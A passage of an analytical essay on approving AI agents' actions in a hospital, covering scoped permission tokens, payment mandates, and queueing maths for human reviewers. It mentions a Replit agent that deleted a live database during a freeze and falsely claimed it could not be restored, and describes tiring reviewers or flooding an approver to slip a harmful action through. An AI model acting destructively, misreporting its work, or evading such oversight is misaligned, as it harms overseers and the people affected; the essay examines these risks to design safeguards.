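A reviewer who approved the orders one at a time might also have missed the fault, since a single small order could look normal. The fault was visible in the total, and in the mismatch between the orders entering the router and those leaving it, but Knight had no control that compared the two. The host of an AI agent would need this kind of check as well as limits on single actions. If the hospital's security manager asked for one server to be disconnected and the agent was working on its fortieth, the host should stop the agent without waiting for anyone to understand why.

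The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had applied to Knight for over a year when the accident happened. Knight's staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They had not asked what would happen if the router failed. A legal duty to have limits is therefore not enough unless someone tests them by deliberately trying to exceed them. The hospital could do this safely on a copy of its network.

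### A signed permission for the hospital's agent

A bank checks purchases against facts about an account, whereas an agent with a scoped permission carries its limits with it. The permission is usually a token, a short digital document with a signature that any program can verify but only the issuer can produce.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes how an organisation could use such tokens to control agents. It is a proposal from Cloudflare, which sells network security, and does not show that the whole design works, but two of its main parts are existing internet standards. Token Exchange lets a program swap a token for another with different limits. DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it.

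Suppose the outside reviewer in the national health service approves the search of an employee's mailbox. The permission might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | The hospital's IT agent, acting for the security manager |
| Task | Complaint about leaked patient records |
| Permitted act | Read messages and attachments |
| Target | One employee's mailbox, messages from March |
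| Amount | No more than 300 messages |
| Expiry | Two hours after issue |
| Restriction after the first message | No connections outside the hospital |

The reviewer's office signs the token and ties it to a key held by the host. The language model never receives the key, so hidden instructions in an email cannot make the model reveal it.

Each time the agent asks for a message, the mail server checks the signature, the expiry time, the host's proof that it holds the key, and whether the message falls within the limits. Software can do this in a fraction of a second. However, a DPoP proof covers the address and type of a request but not the details inside it, such as the search terms. Silverlock proposes that the host finalise the complete request, check that version against the permission, and run exactly what it checked.

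The agent may need to delegate part of the work. Suppose it asks a second agent to compare twelve attachments with a list of patients. The first agent exchanges its token for one that covers those attachments for ten minutes. The new token can record both agents and the manager they are acting for, so an investigator can later trace who did what. The standard leaves the new token's limits to the issuing server's policy, so the reviewer's office must require that permissions can only shrink as agents pass them on.

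Withdrawing a permission early is harder than issuing one, because the signature remains valid after the office decides to withdraw it. The mail server could check with the office before every message that the permission still stands, but then the search stops whenever the office's system is down. Alternatively, the office could issue tokens that last five minutes and renew them, but an agent reading one message a second would finish all 300 before the first renewal. For a task this short, the limit on the number of messages protects the employee better than the power to withdraw permission.

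The restriction in the last row comes from what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet, under which an agent that reads sensitive material loses some of its other powers for the rest of the task. The host first closes the agent's outside connections, then releases a private message only when every part of the system has confirmed the change. Some harmless work will fail, but an agent that could still reach the internet could send private mail anywhere before a person noticed.

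Disconnecting a server is a single act, so it suits a narrower permission. In the UT Austin lecture slides, the approval contains a digital fingerprint of the exact request, expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before acting, the host rechecks that the facts behind the approval still hold. If doctors have started using the server in the meantime, the approval is void and the agent must prepare a new request. Afterwards the host records what happened, because the agent's report is not reliable evidence.

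All these checks establish that the agent stayed within its permission. They cannot establish that the reviewer should have granted it.

### Payment mandates for agents

Shopping agents combine the two methods. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the EU has no special regime for payments by agents, so the ordinary confirmation rules apply. According to Ashurst, another law firm, those rules require the customer to confirm when an agent starts a payment for them or sets up an arrangement that lets a shop collect payments later. A customer who has to confirm each purchase on their phone gains little from delegating the shopping.

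A customer can authorise an agent's purchases once by signing a payment mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy, up to what price, from whom and until when. The shop and the bank can then check each purchase against the mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, used one form of mandate for a basket the customer has seen and another for purchases the agent makes later within set limits.

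The new EU payment law would similarly let a customer confirm an agreement once for repeated bank transfers, whose amounts could then vary in circumstances the agreement sets out. It is unclear how far the banking regulator will extend this to agents.

The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that payment companies will have to verify that an agent is legitimate and find ways to make sure its payments match the customer's instructions. The second task is much harder. Electronic Payments International gives the example of an agent told to find a flight for less than €500, which might obey the instruction and still book something the customer did not want. A €480 ticket with an overnight wait at an airport would pass every check in the mandate. If the customer complains, the signed mandate will help to settle a dispute about the price or the airline, but not about what the customer meant.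 Ashurst considers it unclear who would be liable when an agent misreads its instructions.

### Why rules work for payments, and where they would work for agents

A bank can approve payments without a person reading each request because somebody wrote the rule beforehand, the bank holds its own data, companies count the errors, and the bank can often reverse or absorb a loss. The hospital's agent meets these conditions for only some of its actions.

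A usable rule must depend on facts that software can check. Deleting old records suits this kind of rule, because the agent can be allowed to delete a file if the legally required retention period has passed, no court case or complaint concerns the file, and a backup exists. The hospital could also write a rule for the server, for example that the agent may disconnect any machine outside a list of clinical systems, one at a time, for up to 30 minutes. A rule for the mailbox can specify the dates and number of messages the agent may read, but it is much harder to write one that determines whether a complaint is serious enough to justify reading someone's mail.

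The bank also doesn't have to rely on the shop's word, because it keeps the customer's balance itself. For deletions, the authoriser could get the retention dates from a records office and confirmation of the backup from the backup system. For the server, it would need a current list of the machines that doctors are using, from a source the agent cannot change. Such a list may not exist, and an out-of-date one would be dangerous. For the mailbox search, nearly all the relevant information comes from the hospital that wants to carry it out. The authoriser might hold a record of earlier searches, so it could at least detect repeated searches of the same employee's mailbox.

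Customers find many payment errors themselves by reading their statements. People also quickly notice a wrongly disconnected server, because someone cannot work. But a wrongly deleted record may go unnoticed until a patient needs it years later. An employee whose mailbox was searched may never learn about it unless the hospital has to tell them, and people may disagree about whether the search was wrong.

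Even if everyone agreed on what counts as an error, a single hospital would struggle to prove that its agent's error rate is low. If an agent makes no errors in a series of independent actions, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate at about three divided by the number of actions. To show a rate below 0.13%, the most lenient of the European card limits, the hospital would need about 2,300 searches without an error, which would take 46 years at 50 searches a year. Two hundred such hospitals could pool their results and reach that number in about three months, but only if they all ran the same agent under the same rules. The next version of the model might also behave differently.

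Reversal is the condition that a designer can do most to change. The host could make deletion reversible by hiding files for 90 days before erasing them. Deleting records, which sounds like the most dangerous of the three actions, would then be the easiest to authorise automatically. The UT Austin slides describe an agent from the software company Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent claimed that nobody could restore the data, but a restore worked. An agent should have no access to the backups.

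The server can be reconnected, and insurance could cover the cost of an interruption, but money is a poor remedy for a patient whose treatment was delayed. Reading a mailbox cannot be undone, although the hospital could compensate the employee.

Payments are becoming harder to reverse. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) warns that an instant transfer that arrives within ten seconds on a Sunday cannot be recalled on Monday. Checks that relied on a delay before settlement therefore stop working, which strengthens the case for the EU's planned duty to monitor payments before they go through. Similarly, an operator that gives an agent a faster way to act may remove a safeguard without changing any of the approval rules.

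### What a rule cannot decide about a mailbox

A bank does not check whether the customer needs the shoes, because the person who confirms the payment is normally the one whose money is at stake. In the mailbox search, the hospital signs the request but the employee loses privacy. The employee has not consented, so the authoriser's judgement that the search is necessary and proportionate has to take the place of consent.

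Two requests could have identical fields, each seeking messages from March in one mailbox because of a complaint about leaked records. In one case, somebody has been selling patients' files. In the other, a nurse has sent a regulator evidence that the hospital concealed deaths, and the managers want to know what else the nurse has said. Software that compares fields would treat the two requests alike. The hospital could add an exception for people who report wrongdoing, but the next difficult case will depend on something else that nobody thought to list.

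Necessity also depends on what else the hospital could have done, such as checking the patient database's access log or asking the employee. A fixed rule can require particular steps first, but it cannot list every less intrusive method that might be available in a given case. A language model could weigh reasons like these, but it would then be an automatic approver exercising judgement instead of a fixed rule, with the errors already measured in coding agents.

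People can settle much of this in advance, as legislatures already do. The American wiretap statute allows wiretaps only for listed crimes, and the EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition searches for suspects in the same way. In both cases, lawmakers decided part of the proportionality question once, for everybody. Silverlock's task templates could serve the same purpose for agents. A panel that included staff representatives might approve a template for investigating leaks. The template would require a check of the database log first, cover at most 31 days, and exclude messages to lawyers, doctors and trade unions. Software would then reject any request that did not fit the template.

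This reply seems right about much of the work. Most requests in a busy system probably resemble earlier ones, and a panel with an afternoon to debate a template may judge better than a tired reviewer with three minutes. The panel's template would also treat similar employees alike, unlike the Utah judges.

Template approval is weaker at checking whether a case belongs under the template. The hospital chooses the label, and the managers in the nurse's case would sincerely choose "leak". A template broad enough to cover every leak also begins to raise the old objection to general warrants. The payment rules suggest a partial remedy, which is to let the template handle routine checks but require a person to decide afresh after a set number of uses, or whenever the hospital asks for the same employee's mail a second time. But the nurse's mailbox needs protection the first time. If an intrusion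 cannot be reversed, a person still has to ask why the hospital wants this employee's mail, though the template can shorten that review by settling the routine points.

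## Calculating the delay and volume at which human approval fails

Human approval can fail because there are too few reviewers, decisions arrive too late for the action to be useful, or reviewers stop reading the requests. Hiring more reviewers solves the first problem but helps less with late decisions, since reading a request takes time even when there is no queue. It may not help at all when reviewers stop reading because they almost never see a harmful request. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of where each failure begins, though several of the inputs are guesses.

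### How many reviewers a given volume needs

Let λ be the number of requests that reach an office each hour, and s the average review time in hours. Then

reviewers busy at any moment = λ × s

Utah's judges took about three minutes per warrant, or 0.05 hours. At that pace, 1,000 requests an hour keep 50 reviewers busy. Nobody can read for every minute of a shift, so if the office plans for reviewers to be busy 80% of the time, it needs 63 seats. Filling a seat day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, and one employee works about 1,700, so the office needs about 325 staff.

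A country could afford that. The office would decide 8.76 million requests a year, about 29 times as many as the British communications data office. But three minutes was the median review time, and staffing depends on the mean, which is higher if a few reviews take much longer. Many of the Utah judges also seem to have skimmed. At twelve minutes per request, the same volume would require nearly 1,300 staff.

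Hiring also has to keep up with growth. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, shows that a workload growing by a fixed percentage each year always eventually overtakes a staff growing by a fixed number of people. If the staff doubles and hiring then stops, a workload growing by 30% a year brings the workload per person back to its earlier level in 2.6 years. Naito had patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind, and agents' requests might grow much faster. If they doubled every year, the workload per person would be back to its earlier level in one year.

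Naito therefore prefers to limit the work that applicants can submit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a similar limit for agents, based on a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This seems sensible, because a shortage of reviewers then causes delays, which the hospital will notice, rather than careless reading, which it would probably miss.

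### Why requests wait even when there are enough reviewers

Let ρ be the share of time that a single reviewer is busy. Suppose requests arrive at random, the reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average wait before a review starts is then

mean wait = ρ × s / (1 − ρ)

| Share of time busy | Requests per hour | Mean wait | Wait plus three-minute review |
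|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 16 | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 27 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 19.8 | 297 minutes | 300 minutes |

Between the last two rows, requests rise by only 10%, but the wait becomes eleven times as long. Requests arrive at random and sometimes cluster, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has hardly any spare time to clear the clusters.

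The formula is a special case of one that *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies to people who check an AI system's work. The general version also multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. The table assumes c is 1. If every review took exactly three minutes, c would be 0 and the waits would halve.

Sharing one queue among many reviewers helps far more. If 63 reviewers can each take any request, and 1,000 requests arrive at random each hour, about one request in 20 has to wait, and the average wait is under a second. If the same 63 people each had a separate queue, the average wait would be nearly 12 minutes. This favours a national office over a reviewer for each hospital, although a national reviewer knows less about each hospital's network.

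The assumption that requests arrive at random is the weakest one for agents, because many of them may run the same software and react to the same event. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents in 300 hospitals each send ten requests within a minute. The 63 reviewers decide 21 requests a minute, so the last of those 3,000 waits nearly two and a half hours. Ordinary requests keep arriving at about 17 a minute, which leaves capacity for only about four extra decisions a minute, so clearing the backlog would take eleven and a half hours.

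### How much approval slows an agent down

Let t be the time an agent takes per action, f the share of its actions that need approval, and L the latency of each approval. If the agent stops while it waits, then

time with approval ÷ time without = 1 + f × L / t

An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 1,000 seconds for 100 actions. If one of those actions needs a three-minute approval, the work takes 1,180 seconds, or 18% longer. If one action in ten needs approval, the work takes 2.8 times as long as it would with no approvals. If each review also waits 12 minutes in a queue, the work takes 1.9 times as long when one action in 100 needs approval, and ten times as long when one in ten does.

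The same figures show how many agents one person can supervise. If one action in ten needs approval, a single agent keeps a reviewer busy 64% of the time, so two would be too many. If one in 100 does, six agents take up nearly all of a reviewer's time. An agent waiting for approval sends no new requests, which stops the queue from growing forever, but an operator with idle agents has a reason to start more.

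An agent does not always have to stop work while it waits for approval. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that put their questions to the same person and can work on other parts of their tasks while they wait. They found that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it loses less time by waiting. Their agents ask for missing information, and can withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves, as they sometimes do. An agent cannot find permission in the files, but the hospital's agent could check the patient database's access log while its mailbox request waits. If the agent could explain the leak from the log, it could withdraw the request, and nobody would have to read the employee's mail.

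Most current uses seem able to tolerate some delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and that only five of its 20 detailed case studies needed real-time responses. Those figures cover a whole response, though, which would take far longer with ten approvals than with one.

### When the decision comes too late

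Hospitals already face this problem with medicines. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, inspectors expect pharmacists in American hospitals to review nearly every order before the patient gets the drug, except when waiting could cause harm. In the emergency department of a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, nurses could take antibiotics from a cabinet without waiting for the pharmacist.

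*Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* describes a hospital where pharmacists took a median of 21 minutes to approve an intravenous antibiotic, and 37% of all antibiotic doses went ahead without prior approval. The hospital then rearranged the pharmacists' queue so that urgent antibiotics stood out, had the pharmacy prepare more of the doses, and trained the staff. The median approval time fell to 7 minutes, and the share of doses without prior approval fell to 7%. The time until patients got their first intravenous dose barely changed, going from 50 minutes to 51.

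The project suggests that people bypass a slow approval less often once it becomes faster. But the hospital changed several things at once, so the faster queue may not explain all of the improvement, and the project did not record how many errors the pharmacists caught. The hospital sped up approval mostly by putting urgent requests first, since it expected only about 12 extra intravenous orders a day for the pharmacy.

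An exception that is easy to use can also become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which health workers had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves through an emergency procedure. Many of these cases were probably not emergencies.

### When reviewers stop reading

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a reviewer spends three minutes on each request. The reviewer would read for an average of 500 hours between harmful requests. Someone who reads for 80% of a 1,700-hour working year would see, on average, fewer than three of them.

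The office with 325 staff would receive about 876 harmful requests a year. If its reviewers caught 88% of them, as airport screeners did with projected weapons, about 105 would get through. If they caught 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 757 would get through. The staffing calculation does not predict the catch rate.

A reviewer who refused 1% of the harmless requests would make about 100 wrong refusals for every harmful request that arrived. The hospitals would soon learn to treat a refusal as a mistake, even when it was right.

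Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) models what happens when a human reviewer tires. An automatic guard scores each action's risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer, who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, each further review lowers the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Dangerous actions therefore get through if the guard sends too few actions for review, or if it sends so many that the reviewer tires and misses them.

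Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult. Turan had labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run.

| Reviews before the person tires (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
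| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, more oversight makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption about tiredness and that the simulation involved no people. The assumption also leaves out the option of adding reviewers. With C at 25, five reviewers could take 25 actions each and catch everything without tiring. So the model shows what happens when an office sends one person too much work, not that sending everything to people is harmful in itself. Breaks might help as much as extra reviewers.

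The simulated attack is more worrying. An attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones to tire the reviewer first. With C at 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions, which software can produce in a few minutes.

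The paper also reports a test of whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky. Three reviewers sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would make two reviewers agree 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree about 71% of the time.

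However, these reviewers were language models that Turan had instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules. The pragmatic model rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe. The result mainly shows how far an instruction about risk can shift a model's judgement on hard cases. Human officers with the same training might or might not agree more.

Better evidence of overload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its programmers' output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from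 39% to 21%.

Each reviewer was doing about as much real reviewing as before, so these figures do not mean that reviewers became lazy. The volume of changes had tripled, so the 21% that received comments amounted to about two thirds more commented changes than before, and there were 50% more reviewers to write those comments. The extra changes went through with silent approvals, which roughly doubled for the typical reviewer, or with a check by software alone.

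Programmers did not reverse a larger share of the changes afterwards. Perhaps the software reviewers were good enough, or most of the changes that lost human review were safe. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many kinds of defect, so the figures rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

Bartolucci and Vivo explain why a conscientious reviewer might behave this way. Every minute spent on one item delays all the others in the queue, so as the queue grows, it makes sense to check only the items that look risky and to spend less time on each. In one of their examples, when risky items become more common, the reviewer raises the threshold for checking an item from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Understaffing can therefore lead reviewers to read less without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

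### Limits for the mailbox and the server

Suppose one office serves 300 hospitals. A reviewer should spend perhaps twelve minutes on a mailbox request, and the request can wait a day or more, so queues hardly matter and capacity depends on the number of staff. Twenty reviewers who read for 80% of their working hours could decide about 136,000 requests a year, or nearly nine a week from each hospital. That is probably more than a hospital needs if its agents ask only when there is a complaint. If each hospital sent 40 requests a day, the office would need about 640 reviewers.

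Reviewers may also stay more careful when they read requests to search mailboxes. If one request in 50 is unjustified, a reviewer sees a bad one about every ten hours. Nobody knows the real share, but managers who ask to search an employee's mail probably have bad reasons more often than once in 10,000 requests.

For the server, the deadline sets the limit. Let d be the time until a decision becomes useless. With one reviewer and the assumptions behind the table of waiting times, the share of decisions that take longer than d is

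late decisions = e^(−d × (1 − ρ) / s)

where e is about 2.718, and d and s are in the same units. If the intruder needs ten minutes to copy the records, a lone reviewer with three-minute reviews can answer 95% of requests in time only by being busy no more than 10% of the time. That means two requests an hour and a great deal of sitting idle, like a fire crew. The pool of 63 reviewers would also answer about 96% in time, while being busy for most of the day.

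If the intruder needs only one minute, about 72% of decisions come too late even when a reviewer starts reading at once, so hiring more reviewers can't lower that share. Shortening the application might, but a reviewer can hardly find out in a minute whether doctors are using the server.

The urgent procedure changes the calculation because the deadline then applies to reconnecting the server. Suppose the agent may disconnect it immediately for up to 30 minutes. A lone reviewer can now take 14 requests an hour instead of two, which keeps them busy 70% of the time, and still decide 95% of cases within the limit. The other 5% need a rule for whether the server reconnects automatically, which protects the doctors' work, or stays disconnected, which protects the records.

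### A mixed system

Suppose the agents in a country make a million high-impact requests an hour, and 100 of them are harmful. Having people review all million requests at three minutes each would take about 322,000 staff. If an automatic approver referred one request in 1,000 to a person and decided the others itself, the office with 325 staff could handle those referrals.

Some hospitals already divide prescriptions this way, though less sharply. In a Chinese children's hospital, rules release or block most orders, and pharmacists review the other 4% or so, more than 7,000 a month, according to *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system*. At three minutes each, those reviews would occupy two or three people.

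The office cannot simply choose to receive one request in 1,000, because the number depends on the approver's errors. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of harmful requests that the approver misses, and w the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then

share referred = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × w

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, nearly all the referrals are false alarms. An approver that misses 11% of harmful requests and refers only one request in 1,000 can wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of harmless requests. Anthropic found in March 2026 that its approver wrongly flagged 0.4%, and that the faster first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%.

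Some tests found much higher error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a benchmark from universities in Hong Kong and Zurich that used deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as requests to clean up old files or cancel a job. Anthropic's approver missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Ordinary work should produce fewer errors because the benchmark's instructions were unclear by design. The table applies each pair of error rates to the million requests.

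| Approver | Harmless requests referred per hour | Harmful requests referred | Harmful requests missed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of one referral in 1,000, with 11% missed | 911 | 89 | 11 | 325 |
| Anthropic's approver, March | 4,000 | 83 | 17 | 1,320 |
| Its first stage alone | 85,000 | 93 | 7 | 27,400 |
| Its results on ambiguous tasks | 198,000 | 19 | 81 | 63,800 |

The number of false alarms determines how many people the office must hire, but those people never see the harmful requests that the approver misses. Even in the first row, 11 missed requests an hour add up to about 96,000 a year. If the office checked a random 100 of the allowed requests every hour, it would find one of these misses about every 900 hours, so it would have to plant test requests to measure how often the approver fails.

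The approver largely solves the problem that harmful actions are rare. In the first row, about one referral in 11 is harmful, so a reviewer sees one every 34 minutes instead of every 500 hours. Reviewers should find it easier to stay alert at that rate, and they also know that the approver referred each action for a reason.

Referring a flagged request to a person is weaker than blocking it, because the person may let it through. If the approver misses a share m of harmful requests and people catch a share q of those they see, the system stops (1 − m) × q of all harmful requests. If the approver misses 11% and reviewers catch 90% of the rest, the system stops 80%, whereas the approver alone would stop 89% by blocking everything it flagged. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the approver blocked. If the approver had referred those commands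 to the testers and they had decided the same way, together they would have stopped 13% of all the dangerous commands.

In this arrangement, people contribute mainly by releasing harmless requests. That helps a hospital whose agent needs to disconnect a server, but the public might expect human review to make the system stricter. To make it stricter, the office would also have to review some requests that the approver was ready to allow. For example, it could require a person to decide on every mailbox search, regardless of the approver's decision.

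Average delay is a misleading measure of such a system. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) presents a model but no measurements. In the model, the average depends mainly on the share of requests that go to people. If one request in 1,000 takes three minutes, the average extra delay is 0.18 seconds. Nearly all requests are answered almost immediately, but the few that take minutes are the ones the approver found suspicious, which may include an urgent request to disconnect a server.

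The office also needs a rule for times when referrals exceed its capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes that the automatic system should then tolerate more errors so that it refers fewer cases. This would be dangerous with agents, because an attacker could send thousands of doubtful but harmless requests to make the system more lenient, and then send the harmful one. Pausing the agents that send the most requests would be safer, provided the host still let them take the few urgent actions that are reversible.
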